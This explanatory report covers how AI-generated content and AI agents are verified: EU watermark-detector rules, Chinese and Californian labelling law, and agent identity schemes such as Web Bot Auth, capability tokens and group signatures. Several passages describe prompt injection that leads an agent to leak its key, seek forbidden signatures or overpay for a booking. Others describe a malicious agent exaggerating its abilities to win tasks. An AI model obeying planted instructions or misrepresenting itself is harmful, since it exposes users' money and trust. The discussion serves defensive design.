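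Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups must always get free access "without any restriction on the volume of requests". The current services don't obviously provide this. Google's portal has daily limits, and OpenAI asks newsrooms and fact-checkers to apply for higher limits, with no guarantee of approval. The companies might make separate arrangements for these groups. The requirement is also in tension with measure 3.3 of the Code, which encourages companies to limit the rate of requests as a defence against attacks. Pang and colleagues needed a few hundred queries for a forgery, and a newsroom could legitimately make that many in a day.

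Sub-measure 2.1.2 requires that the public have access to the detector if the content may reach them, but it allows an exception for watermarks in ordinary text, because the results may mislead. Even then, the company must give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, who can come from any of the groups just listed. The restriction must end when more reliable methods become the norm. Anthropic's list of eligible organisations is close to the Code's. OpenAI's is narrower, since it leaves out newspapers, fact-checkers and the police unless they are studying text marking. OpenAI describes its policy as consistent with the Code, but that is hard to reconcile with the Code's wording, although the Code allows "appropriate access controls".

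To protect privacy, sub-measure 2.1.3 of the Code says a company must delete each file immediately after the test and can use it only for detection, with narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse. Google keeps a fingerprint for 24 hours, which may comply because the rules forbid keeping an exact copy but allow minimal data for security. The Code also encourages companies to accept, where feasible, a derivative of the file that doesn't reveal its meaning.

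### What a signed answer is worth

Sub-measure 2.1.2 also lets anyone who checks a file ask to download the result with a digital signature. This rule may turn out to be more useful than it looks. The signed document must include a hash of the file, the time and the identity of the detector.

A signed result lets a reader confirm that the company gave that answer about that exact file, and the company can't later deny it. Without a signature, a newspaper that reported a match would have only a screenshot, which anybody can fake. If the company tells a newspaper that a picture carries its mark and later tells a court that the same picture doesn't, the two signed results prove the contradiction.

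The signature does not prove that the answer was true. A company that decided from the start to deny generating a particular picture could sign the same false answer every time. If the picture has changed at all, the company could also use that as an excuse, since even recompressing a file changes the hash and can damage the watermark. Still, a signed answer is the closest thing in the Code to a check on the operator's honesty, and it takes very little computation to produce, unlike the proofs in PVMark, which can take minutes per text.

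The Code has little else of that kind. It does not require companies to commit to their watermark keys in advance, as they would in VOW. In a May 2026 study of text marking, the European Commission (2026) judged techniques by their effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability. Reliability included how hard a mark is to learn and forge. All five criteria are about how well the technique works, so a detector could score highly on every one while its owner lied about the few cases that mattered.

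### When a company closes or replaces its detector

Sub-measure 2.1.4 lets a company retire a detector only if it provides another that is at least as good and still recognises old content. This means people in 2030 can still check a text from 2026. It also seems to require a company to keep testing for watermarks made with its old keys, even a key it suspects someone has stolen.

If a company stops offering a detector it built and provides no replacement, for instance because the company is closing, it must make the detector available to the EU's market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the AI Act. The regulators must keep the detector confidential and can use it to test old content "where necessary".

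This is a limited kind of escrow. It is better than Clipper's in one way, because no copy exists outside the company while the company is operating, so thieves have no government database to attack. It also mostly removes the danger of a custodian forging marks in a working company's name, although a dishonest official could still backdate a forged text to before the closure.

The greater weakness is that nobody deposits anything beforehand. The company has to hand over a working detector when it may have no money, engineers or fear of fines. A liquidator might sell the key with the other assets, or a disgruntled employee might delete it. A yearly deposit with a custodian would be safer, but it would create a second copy that could leak.

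The rule also makes no provision for anyone except authorities in the EU. A newspaper that could test pictures itself before the closure would have to ask a regulator afterwards, and the regulator could refuse. A company that relies on someone else's watermark also has no detector to hand over, so if a small firm that marks its pictures with SynthID closed, people would still depend on Google to check them.

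### One question for many detectors

At present someone who wants to know whether an AI made a picture has to guess which company's detector to ask. Measure 3.4 gives companies until February 2, 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, and lets them choose from four routes:

- **A standard way to ask.** Every detector accepts requests in the same format, so one program can send a picture to several companies and understand the replies.
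- **A signpost.** The content contains a second mark, which anyone can read, that tells software whose detector to use.
- **A shared detector.** A consortium runs one service for its members, and any other signatory can join.
- **Something else** that works about as well.

The routes differ in how often they produce false alarms, which add up across detectors as they do across keys. If software sends a human-written text to 20 companies' detectors, and each independently flags 1% of unmarked texts, the chance that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A signpost avoids this because the software queries only one detector.

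Anyone can read a signpost, so an attacker can probably erase it or replace it with one that points to the wrong company, whose detector will then find nothing. Either attack is less serious than forging the watermark itself. Software could try the other detectors whenever the first found nothing, but this would bring back the false alarms.

Google's portal is already close to a shared detector. To count under the third route, it would have to be open to every signatory on fair terms, but Google has not published its terms for partners. None of the first three routes requires a company to give up its key, so while a shared format or a signpost makes a check easier to request, the same company still carries it out.

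### Checking under Chinese and Californian law

China's rules on labelling AI content, in force since September 1, 2025, rely mainly on metadata. Providers must record in each file that an AI made it, along with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The label is in a standard format, so anyone with suitable software can read it without asking the provider or the government. Social media platforms must check for the label and warn their users when they find it.

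This openness also lets anyone forge a label that attributes content to another company, because the national standard doesn't require a signature that the public can verify. It only has a field in which a provider can put information to protect the label's integrity. The rules forbid forgery and rely on punishment to deter it, whereas content credentials rely on cryptography. The rules also encourage watermarks but don't require companies to let the public use their watermark detectors.

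California's AI Transparency Act takes the opposite approach and requires providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users to run a detector. A 2025 amendment moved the law's starting date to August 2, 2026, the same day as the EU's. Each provider must let the public check for free whether its system made or altered a picture, video or sound recording. It must also let people use the detector through other software, without visiting its website.

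Californians therefore don't need the company's individual approval to use its detector, but everyone has to go through its server. The company can impose reasonable limits on access to counter demonstrable security risks. The law doesn't cover text, so it doesn't address the question on which the EU makes its largest exception.

### Relying on an answer from another country

The EU's rules apply to anyone who sells AI there, but they don't require a company to host its detector in Europe. A cloud service only has to be accessible to users in the EU. If a French newspaper uploads a picture of identifiable people, the company can process it in the United States as long as it follows the EU's rules on sending personal data abroad.

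A server in Frankfurt would help protect the newspaper's privacy more than it would guard against false answers. The company would still control the software and the key, so it could give a false answer as easily as it could from California. To avoid relying on the company, the newspaper would have to run the test on its own computer. Measure 3.5, one of the Code's optional measures, encourages work on public detectors that people can run locally. Such detectors already exist for content credentials.

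European authorities have some power over foreign companies. Under measure 4.4 of the Code, a regulator with a good reason can demand access to a signatory's marking system and detector. It could then test the detector blind on a mix of marked and human-written texts. The Code doesn't make clear whether "access" includes the key or only use of the service, and without the key the regulator can't repeat a disputed test independently. EU product law also lets the regulator demand technical documents and data.

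Countries with smaller markets have less leverage. A Kenyan regulator or newspaper could apply for Anthropic's text detector, but Anthropic's list mentions only civil society groups from the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic have long excluded China and Russia from the countries they serve, and China blocks most of Google's services. People there may be unable to test content that still reaches them.

The company's own government may be able to force it to keep data, as well as ask for access. OpenAI's promise not to store files has an exception for legal orders. In May 2025 an American judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would normally have deleted. A similar order could make a company record who had checked which picture.

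It is less clear whether a government could dictate a detector's answer. In 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way in, so no higher court decided how far such orders can go. An order to lie about a watermark would be more extreme, and an American company would have a strong case against it. A Chinese company would find it harder to refuse, because China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to help the intelligence services and keep their work secret. Chinese law therefore matters for TikTok's detector, as American law does for Google's.

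No government is known to have forced a company to falsify a detector's result. But if one did, and forbade the company to disclose it, a foreign ministry would see only an ordinary result with a valid signature.

A ministry that won't accept this can use a forensic detector, which looks for traces that AI models leave by accident and so doesn't need a key. Nvidia makes one for video, and Google sells businesses one for pictures, according to InfoQ (2026). A state could also build its own and run it without anyone's permission. But in June 2026 the Code's drafters judged that forensic detectors were not yet accurate enough to meet the AI Act's requirements, and made them optional.

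## 2024 to 2026: keys that identify AI agents

When an AI agent contacts a hotel's website, the hotel may want proof of what software the agent is, who runs it, whom it acts for and what it is allowed to do. A bank would ask for the same proof before letting an agent move money, and another agent might ask for it before sharing a task.

### Why a human login doesn't fit

A website recognises a person by a password, a fingerprint or a code sent to their phone, and assumes that the same person will come back. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains why this approach fails for agents. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run many identical copies at once. An agent may exist for a single task and remember nothing afterwards. It may also start sub-agents that need only some of its permissions.

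Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations let their agents share an API key, which is a password for software, and only 21.9% give agents identities of their own. If 50 agents share a key and one of them deletes a customer's records, nobody can tell from the log which one did it, and cancelling the key stops all 50. Letting an agent use its owner's password is even riskier, because the agent can then do anything the owner can.

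OAuth, a standard used by many "log in with Google" buttons, lets a user give an app limited access without revealing a password. According to Otsuka and colleagues, it works well when a user gives access directly to an app, but not when the app then passes some of that access to an agent, which passes some to another agent.

### Early proposals and NIST's project

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that others could use to look up information about it. The next year, South and colleagues proposed extending OAuth with credentials that record what a user has authorized an agent to do. In *VET Your Agent* (2025), Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues objected that the identifiers were voluntary and that neither proposal ensured that an action came from the agent rather than the company hosting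 it.

In February 2026, NIST, the American standards institute that helped to run the Clipper programme, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST (2026) asked companies how they identify agents, keep records that nobody can later deny, and limit the harm from hidden instructions. It received over 600 formal responses, but its project to demonstrate working systems was still at the planning stage in November, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the existing standards in April and found none that covered an agent's whole life cycle. Methods for proving an identity were much more developed than methods for passing on permissions.

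### How a website checks a signed request

The most widely used protocol so far is Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare, which handles traffic on behalf of many websites, proposed it in May 2025. A working group of the IETF, the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it on September 1, 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. It is still a draft, which Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe as follows:

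1. The company that hosts the agent creates a key pair. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own website.
2. When the agent sends a request to a hotel's website, the host adds three lines. One gives the web address of the public key, another lists which parts of the request the signature covers and when it expires, and the third contains the signature.
3. The hotel's server, or a network company acting for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It keeps the public key for later requests.
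4. If the signature is valid, the hotel can recognise the host by that web address and decide whether to allow, slow down or block its agents.

Websites used to identify programs by the name a program gives itself, which anyone can copy, and by its IP address, which many customers of a cloud company may share. Web Bot Auth is a clear improvement, but a valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at a particular web address signed certain parts of the request. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anybody authorised the request.

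A host can also comply with the draft by signing only the name of the hotel's website and the address of the host's own key. Anyone who sees the request, such as a company relaying the traffic, could then reuse the signature on a different request to that hotel until the signature expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute. For a booking, the host should also sign a hash of the message body, which would normally contain the room and the price, but the draft leaves this optional.

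OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google signs only some of its agent's requests and advises websites to keep relying mainly on older checks. Visa and Mastercard have used the same foundation for agent payments.

### Booking a room in Paris

Web Bot Auth doesn't cover delegation. In the draft's example, an agent uses another company's browser and both sign the request. The two signatures show that the browser passed on a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

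Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose to fill this gap with capability tokens, which are signed statements of what an agent may do. Their example is a trip for two from Los Angeles to Paris, with a coordinating agent called Atlas and a hotel agent called Haven. Combined with Web Bot Auth, and with some details added for illustration, it could work like this:

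1. The traveller, Ana, signs a token that lets Atlas arrange the trip for up to $5,000 and pass on parts of the job.
2. Atlas signs a narrower token, which lets Haven book hotels for up to $1,200, and attaches Ana's token.
3. Haven finds a room for $1,100 and sends both tokens to the hotel. Its host signs the request with Web Bot Auth.
4. The hotel checks the host's signature on the request.
5. The hotel checks Ana's signature on the first token and Atlas's on the second, and confirms that the second token allows nothing that the first doesn't.
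6. Haven signs a fresh random number from the hotel to show that it is the agent named in the token.
7. The hotel confirms that $1,100 is within the limit and that nobody has revoked either token, and then accepts the booking.

The hotel needs a trustworthy copy of Ana's public key for the fifth step. Subramanian and Sengupta assume that services such as banks have registered their users' keys in advance. That assumption is reasonable for Ana's bank but less so for a hotel she has never visited, which would need someone else to vouch for her key.

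The booking involves four private keys. A thief could do different things with each:

| Key | Who holds it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's key | Ana, in an app on her phone | Sign new permissions in her name, with any spending limit |
| Atlas's key | Atlas's host | Use Ana's token up to $5,000 or pass it on to other agents, and do the same to Atlas's other customers |
| Haven's key | Haven's host | Book hotels within the limits of any tokens Haven has received |
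| The host's web key | Haven's host | Send requests that seem to come from the host's agents, but not spend Ana's money |

A thief would need copies of the tokens as well as Atlas's or Haven's key. The tokens are easier to get because the agents send them to every hotel or airline they deal with, but without the key the thief would fail at the sixth step. Someone who took over the host's website wouldn't need to steal the web key, since they could publish their own key there.

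Even without a theft, the tokens don't guarantee that Ana's agents stay within her budget. Atlas could give each of three sub-agents a $5,000 token, which is within Ana's limit, but together they could spend $15,000. Haven could also use its $1,200 token at ten hotels, none of which can see the other bookings. Somebody has to keep a running total, and Ana's bank or card company is well placed to because the payments go through it.

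Subramanian and Sengupta reduce the danger by first giving the sub-agents tokens that only let them hold rooms and seats. Atlas revokes these and issues tokens for spending money only after the user approves the whole plan.

### Should an agent be able to read its own key?

An attacker can plant instructions in the web pages and e-mails that an agent reads, which is called prompt injection. If the agent's signing key is in the text its model can see, the planted instructions might get the model to send the key to the attacker, who could then use it from any computer.

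Subramanian and Sengupta therefore keep the keys in a wallet, a separate program that signs on request, so the model never has access to the keys. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses the kernel, the core of the operating system, to protect the agent's key.

An attacker who has tricked the model can still request signatures from the wallet, as Horshack got Nikon's camera to sign a picture of a flying pug without stealing its key. The wallet therefore needs its own rules. If the limit is $1,200, it should refuse to sign a $3,000 booking, whatever justification the model generates. Subramanian and Sengupta also recommend that the wallet return the same message for every refusal, so that an attacker can't work out the rules by trial and error.

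The main argument for giving an agent sole control of its key is that a host with the key can impersonate the agent. Grigor and colleagues report that developers have already impersonated their own agents for financial gain. But letting the model read the key would not prevent this, because the host could still read it from its computer's memory. It would also let attackers use prompt injection to make the model reveal the key. A secure chip could hide the key from both the model and the host, but the host would still control what the chip was asked to sign. An agent should therefore only be able to request signatures.

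Grigor and colleagues guard against a dishonest host by checking what the agent did rather than who holds its key. Many hosts send the agent's instructions to a model on another company's servers and receive the reply over an encrypted connection. In their system, VET, a notary certifies a record of this exchange, and the host can keep parts secret, such as its password. Anyone can then check that the agent's decision came from the declared model and instructions.

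They built a trading agent that works this way. Calls with a certified record typically took less than three times as long as ordinary ones, which would be tolerable for a hotel booking. However, the system assumes that the model's provider is honest, and a host can still delay decisions or selectively suppress them.

### Cancelling a key or a permission

If someone steals a host's web key, Web Bot Auth offers no way to revoke it. The host can only remove the key from its website and publish a new one. Other websites keep accepting the old key until they next refresh their copies of the host's keys. In the draft's example, a copy lasts 24 hours. If a hotel's website refreshed its copy at 12.59 p.m. and the host removes the stolen key at 1 p.m., the thief can keep posing as the host to that website until 12.59 p.m. the next day.

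If the host's website is unreachable, other websites must not discard the keys they already have. Otherwise a brief fault would lock out all the host's agents. But a thief who steals a key and takes the host's website offline might be able to use the key for longer.

Capability tokens present a similar choice. A hotel that checks a token entirely on its own computer can't know that Ana cancelled it five minutes ago. Checking with an online service gives the hotel a current answer but makes the booking slightly slower. Subramanian and Sengupta think the delay is usually worth it. However, the service becomes a single point of failure, and whoever runs it learns where Ana's agents are shopping. Short-lived tokens reduce the need for such checks, because a thief has little time to use a token that expires in ten minutes.

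Revocation does at least apply further down the chain. If Ana cancels the token she gave Atlas, a hotel that checks the whole chain will also reject Haven's token. Cancelling the token doesn't undo a booking that Haven has already made.

### Who should issue and list the identifiers?

Several kinds of organisation could vouch for agents. Each has first-hand knowledge of something different:

| Issuer | What it can confirm | Main drawback |
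|---|---|---|
| The user's organisation | Who authorised the agent, and for what | Strangers have little reason to trust a small firm's word |
| The model provider | Which model the agent uses, if it runs on the provider's servers | It can't vouch for models that people run themselves |
| The hosting or network company | Which customer or machine sent the request | A host can impersonate its agents, and a network company can block them from many websites |
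| A payment network | Which card is paying, and how much it has already spent | It is useful mainly for purchases |
| A state registry | The legal identity of the company behind the agent | The state can refuse its critics, and other states may ignore its list |
| Nobody (a decentralised identifier) | That the holder of the same key has come back | Anyone can create thousands of them |

With Web Bot Auth, any company that has a website can issue its own identifiers, just as it can run its own e-mail. This helps companies outside the United States, because a firm in Nairobi can publish a key without asking an American company or its own government. The firm still depends on whoever sold it the web address, since it loses the identifier if it loses the address.

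A decentralised identifier removes that dependence. In *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the person or company that controls an agent creates a key pair and records the identifier on a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many computers. Anyone can look up the public key there. An issuer can add signed credentials stating what the agent may do. Before working with the agent, another agent sends it a fresh challenge, and it answers with these credentials and evidence about its current state, such as its workload.

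Xu and colleagues tested this on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Delays were in seconds, and the fees would have been under a dollar. That is cheap for an agent that runs for a year, but a company that registered a million short-lived agents might have to pay several hundred thousand dollars. Xu and colleagues call the authentication "trustless" in their subtitle, but in their security analysis they assume that the controllers and issuers do their part correctly. The blockchain shows which key belongs to an identifier, but a hotel still has to decide whose statements about the agent to believe.

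InterSAGE combines several issuers. An agent's identity card has separate signatures for its developer, its code, its operator and the setting it runs in, so a thief who broke into the operator's systems couldn't pass the agent off as another developer's work. Permissions go from the developer to the operator, then to a registry and finally to the running agent, and each can only narrow what the one before allowed. A dishonest registry therefore couldn't give an agent powers that the developer and operator had withheld, though it could presumably still refuse to endorse the agent. Zou and colleagues present InterSAGE as a conceptual design and leave the performance tests and detailed proofs to later papers.

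The table suggests a similar division of labour for the Paris trip. Ana or her employer should sign the permission, the host should sign the request, and the card company should enforce the budget. A state registry would be most useful where a hotel or bank needs someone it can sue. Otsuka and colleagues found no federal law on AI identity in the United States, and the EU's digital identity wallets are designed for citizens.

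### Are network companies becoming gatekeepers?

A hotel that sees a valid signature from an unknown web address still has to decide whether to let the agent in. Many websites leave such decisions to a network company such as Cloudflare, which has a list of "verified bots" and, since August 2025, one of "signed agents", which act for individual users. According to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, the platform hosting a signed agent signs the agent's requests, and Cloudflare checks the signatures and requires signed agents to follow its policy.

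Critics think this gives one company too much power. Agent Community, a website about agents, complains that operators have to apply, meet Cloudflare's rules and send enough traffic, and that Cloudflare removes inactive agents. New or little-used agents could therefore struggle to get listed. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* warns that Cloudflare could block a rival of one of its partners. The conflict of interest has probably grown since then, because Cloudflare announced payment wallets for agents in August 2026 (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*).

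Cloudflare replies that others can make lists too, and in October 2025 it proposed a common format for registries, which are lists of web addresses where agents' keys can be found. Anyone could write one and any website could import it, so website owners could choose between competing curators. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) adds a standard "card" on which an agent's host states the agent's purpose and how many requests to expect from it.

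Cloudflare is right that the protocol itself needs no gatekeeper, but Cloudflare will probably become one in practice, as its critics argue, because most small website owners are unlikely to look for another list. C2PA's trust list has the same kind of influence over content credentials. Cloudflare's reply would be more convincing if its customers could replace its list with another in a single step.

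If all the well-known agents sign, some websites may also start blocking any automated visitors that don't. The draft leaves each website free to decide how to treat unsigned visitors. Meunier and Major write, however, that a website can't tell anything about a visitor from a missing signature, because the visitor may be a person or a harmless program.

### A valid identifier and a bad agent

Suppose a hidden instruction on a hotel's web page makes Haven book a dirty room for $1,190 instead of a good one for $1,100. The keys are safe, all the signatures are valid and the price is within the limit. The hotel can prove that Haven had permission to book, even though Ana got a worse room at a higher price.

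An agent can also misrepresent its abilities. Xu and colleagues cite a security analysis of Google's protocol for communication between agents, which found that a malicious agent could win most tasks by exaggerating what it could do, without faking its identity. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its web address and start again at a new one, which Web Bot Auth isn't designed to prevent.

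In October 2026, Cloudflare began checking whether the bots on its verified list continue to behave well, according to its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026). The checks cover, for example, whether a bot obeys a site's published rules for automated visitors and slows down when told to. They can catch a bot that overloads websites, but not one that makes poor decisions for its user.

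Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a separate document, called a profile. In it, a bank would state how much an agent does without human approval, where it works, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. The lowest grade of profile rests on the bank's own evidence, the next on tests in the bank's systems, and the highest on tests by an independent assessor. A new model or tool can void the profile, but an identifier can stay the same when the host replaces the model. Valid signatures from before and after the replacement may therefore come from two quite different agents.

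The host's key is often not specific enough to deal with an agent that misbehaves. If a thousand people use the same agent service and one of them uses it for fraud, a website that receives only the host's signature has to block everyone or no one. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that websites can now act against a single account by using a "Hashed User ID", a scrambled code that distinguishes each of the service's users.

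## Tracing an agent to the person behind it

Checking an agent's signature doesn't reveal who is behind it, because the checker learns only that the agent has a certain key. Linking the agent to a person reveals a secret, such as whose agent asked a clinic about an illness or wrote to a newspaper. An issuer can revoke a stolen signing key, but nobody can take back that knowledge. The objections that Abelson and colleagues raised to key recovery in the 1990s therefore apply directly to tracing agents.

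### Signing as an unnamed member of a group

In *Identity Escrow* (1998), Kilian and Petrank used the example of a car park. The operator needs to know that a driver may enter, and normally has no reason to ask who the driver is. But if someone is murdered there, the police have a good reason to find out who was inside. Kilian and Petrank proposed that the driver prove their right to enter and hand over their identity in a form that only a third party can read.

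They noted that group signatures, which Chaum and van Heyst had introduced in 1991, could do most of this. Each member of a group has their own secret signing key, but the group has a single public key. Anyone can use it to check that some member signed a message, but only an opening authority can tell which member it was, or whether the same member signed two messages.

One way to build this is to put the member's number in every signature, encrypted so that only the authority can read it. This example uses modulus 17 and base 3, as in the earlier ElGamal example. Suppose the authority's private key is 9, its public key is 14, and Bruno is member 5. To sign, Bruno's agent picks a random number, say 4, and computes 3⁴, which is 13, and 5 × 14⁴, which is 14. The signature includes the pair (13, 14). The authority raises 13 to the power of its private key, which gives 13 again, and divides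 14 by the result. The answer is 5, Bruno's number, since 13 × 5 is 14 modulo 17.

If the agent picks 5 as its random number next time, the pair is (5, 9). With numbers of realistic size, nobody without the private key could tell that both pairs hide the same member.

The agent also attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden number belongs to a member with a valid certificate. Clipper required no such proof, so Blaze's false LEAFs passed.

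Kilian and Petrank pointed out another advantage over Clipper. Two people on an encrypted call gain nothing from key escrow, so both have a reason to evade it. A shop benefits from being able to trace a customer who cheats it, and it can turn away any agent that doesn't provide a valid proof.

### A stolen card and a missing camera

Suppose Bruno's agent uses a stolen card number to buy a €900 camera. In a version that Kilian and Petrank adapted from a scheme by Camenisch and Stadler, with some details added for illustration, the shop could trace him like this:

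1. Before any of this happens, an issuer checks Bruno's passport, records that he is member 5 and gives his agent a certificate.
2. The agent signs the order as a member of the group. The signed text includes the shop's name and the time, so nobody can reuse the signature elsewhere.
3. The shop checks the signature with the group's public key, stores the signed order and posts the camera.
4. The card's real owner complains, and the bank takes the money back. The shop shows the signed order to a court, which orders the authority to open the signature.
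5. The authority decrypts the number and gives the court the answer, 5, with a proof that it decrypted correctly.
6. The court orders the issuer to say who member 5 is, and the issuer names Bruno.

The authority and the issuer have to cooperate to trace a signature to Bruno, because the authority doesn't know who member 5 is and the issuer can't read the signatures. Even together they can't sign as Bruno, since his agent generated its own secret key. A dishonest issuer might still enrol a false member under his name, so Bruno should sign his registration, and the court should ask to see the signed copy.

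Opening the signature identifies the registered owner but doesn't prove that the owner committed fraud. The agent might have followed instructions hidden in a web page, or a thief might have copied its key.

### Dividing the power to open

The authority's private key can be divided between offices. Suppose the key, 9, is split so that one office holds 2 and another holds 7. Working modulo 17, the first office raises 13 to the power of 2 and gets 16, and the second raises 13 to the power of 7 and gets 4. Multiplying 16 by 4 gives 13, the same number that the whole key produced. The court can now finish the decryption without anyone putting the key back together. A similar method lets any three offices out of five open a signature.

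This stops a single corrupt employee, or a thief who breaks into one office. It also makes mass surveillance easier to notice. The signatures don't show whose they are, so an official looking for everything Bruno's agent had signed would have to send both offices every signature in the shops' records. But the division doesn't protect against a government that can give orders to both offices, or against offices that approve every request without reading it. Either office can also block a legitimate trace. Kilian and Petrank's version already had this weakness, because nobody can name the signer if the issuer refuses to help or has closed.

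China has built a national system that divides the records instead of a key. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and was written partly by the system's architect and staff of agencies involved in it. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity, including their face, and sends a reference number to the State Information Center, a government body under the economic planning agency. The Center records which agents belong to that number without learning the person's name, and the Ministry doesn't learn which agents the person has. To trace an agent, a legal authority orders the Center to hand over the number and then orders the Ministry to identify the person.

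The Ministry's half was already being used to identify people. More than six million had activated its online ID by May 2025, according to Biometric Update's *China approves Cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme*.

Both halves belong to one state, as Clipper's two agencies did. He and colleagues concede that no technical barrier stops the state from ordering both agencies to cooperate, and that neither agency notifies the person. They argue that the split at least leaves a record at each agency, but admit that no oversight body can currently combine the two records, so it is unclear who would notice abuse. An inspector could compare the totals without seeing any names. If the Ministry had looked up 700 of the Center's reference numbers and the Center had released only 500, the other 200 lookups would need an explanation.

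Although the Center holds only half the secret, it can use the reference number that links all of a person's agents to build a profile that lacks only the name. It can also cut off all those agents at once if an authorised government agency formally requests it. He and colleagues have not settled which agencies may do so or how the owner could appeal.

Shops can't see the reference number, but each agent has a fixed public address, so shops that pool their records can follow an agent from site to site. If it books one household's dental appointments, they may be able to guess whose it is without the Ministry's help. Ordinary group signatures would prevent shops from linking an agent's signatures, but then a shop couldn't recognise and block an agent that had cheated it before.

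### Company records, state registers and proof of personhood

A simpler arrangement is for the company that hosts the agent to keep its customers' names and disclose them when a court orders it to. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares this kind of privacy to a card payment, in which the shop sees that the card is valid and the bank keeps the cardholder's identity private unless a legal order compels disclosure. This arrangement needs no new cryptography, and a shop that receives a request signed with Web Bot Auth already knows which host to name in its application to the court. But the host can look up its own customers whenever it likes, and a thief needs to break into only one company to steal their names. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer may have no host at all.

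Arbel and colleagues propose a state register instead. An agent that does business with the public would eventually have to act through an "A-corp", a company that AIs run and people own. The register would list the company's owners and public keys, and could state what each agent may do, such as make purchases of up to $10,000. A shop would check the agent's signature against the register before accepting an order.

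Registering and checking would both be compulsory. Arbel and colleagues think a voluntary register would fail because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with its owner, and a money launderer would rather not know who the other party is.

The proposal is less clear about privacy. Arbel and colleagues want changes of ownership to be publicly recorded, but say a shop need not learn the owner's name in ordinary dealings. A public register would let a stalker look up the owner as easily as a cheated shop could, while a closed one would give the registrar the power to trace everyone. Finding the owner doesn't guarantee compensation, because owners would normally risk only what they had put into the A-corp. An A-corp with €100 couldn't repay the shop's €900 unless a court made the owner personally liable, which Arbel and colleagues would allow when the company had too little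 capital.

Estonia is one of two countries moving towards a register of some kind. In June 2026 it announced ID numbers for agents so that people wouldn't have to give an agent their whole digital identity (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). The draft plan would link each number to a person in a shared register that the authorities could consult. By October the government had narrowed the plan to one agent per person at first, and experts were warning that even this could create security risks and miss its goals (Daily Baltic, 2026, *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous*).

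Under a scheme separate from the divided one, China had issued more than 2,000 agent identity codes by late July, according to Wang and Xia's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that the national standards agency plans to make the standards for these codes compulsory after trials.

Personhood credentials reveal much less. An issuer checks that someone is a real person and gives them a credential. Their agent can use it to prove that a person is behind it without revealing who. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) cites a 2024 paper on these credentials by Adler, Hitzig and many co-authors. If a website allowed three agents per person, a spammer with 10,000 agents would need credentials from 3,334 people.

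But proof of personhood is usually meant to give each person one account, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that agents don't fit this neatly. An agent's uniqueness depends on its model, operator and abilities, and one person might have good reasons to run fifty. The credential also wouldn't help the shop recover its €900. The shop could perhaps block Bruno's credential, but nobody can name him if the system has no opening authority.

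### What tracing does for victims

He and colleagues argue that logs, reputations and preventive controls are useful but can't compensate a victim who has nobody to sue. This is the best argument for traceability, and it is persuasive for fraud and broken contracts. A shop could demand a deposit from every anonymous agent before dealing with it, but a pedestrian harmed by an agent has no chance to ask for one beforehand.

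Even so, a court might know who Bruno is and still have to work out whether he, the host or the model's developer should pay. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. In the Chinese system, victims also can't trace an agent themselves and depend on a legal authority, which may have little interest in a case about one missing camera.

Professional criminals can pay someone else to register their agents. He et al. expect a black market in verified identities, like those that other real-name systems have produced. China's system checks a person's face only once, so one bribed person could register any number of agents. Tracing therefore works better against careless owners and ordinary cheats than against organised fraud.

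### Surveillance, speech and foreign requests

A government might introduce tracing for serious crimes and later use it for minor offences or against political critics. Stored signatures increase this risk, because an authority could open them years later under looser rules than the ones the owner relied on. Someone who knows this may decide not to have their agent contact a journalist or ask about an illness, even if nobody ever opens a signature. Ring signatures avoid the danger because they prove that the signer belongs to a group without giving any authority the power to identify the signer. That protects a whistleblower, but it wouldn't satisfy a shop that wants to be able to trace an agent to its owner.

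Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks why people want to identify agents. Often a website's owner only wants to be paid or to limit traffic, and neither requires a traceable name. A sensible rule would require traceable signatures for payments and contracts but let agents read public pages and post comments without them. The Chinese system allows this distinction, because registration is voluntary under present law and services may accept unregistered agents. But registration becomes less voluntary in practice as more services require it.

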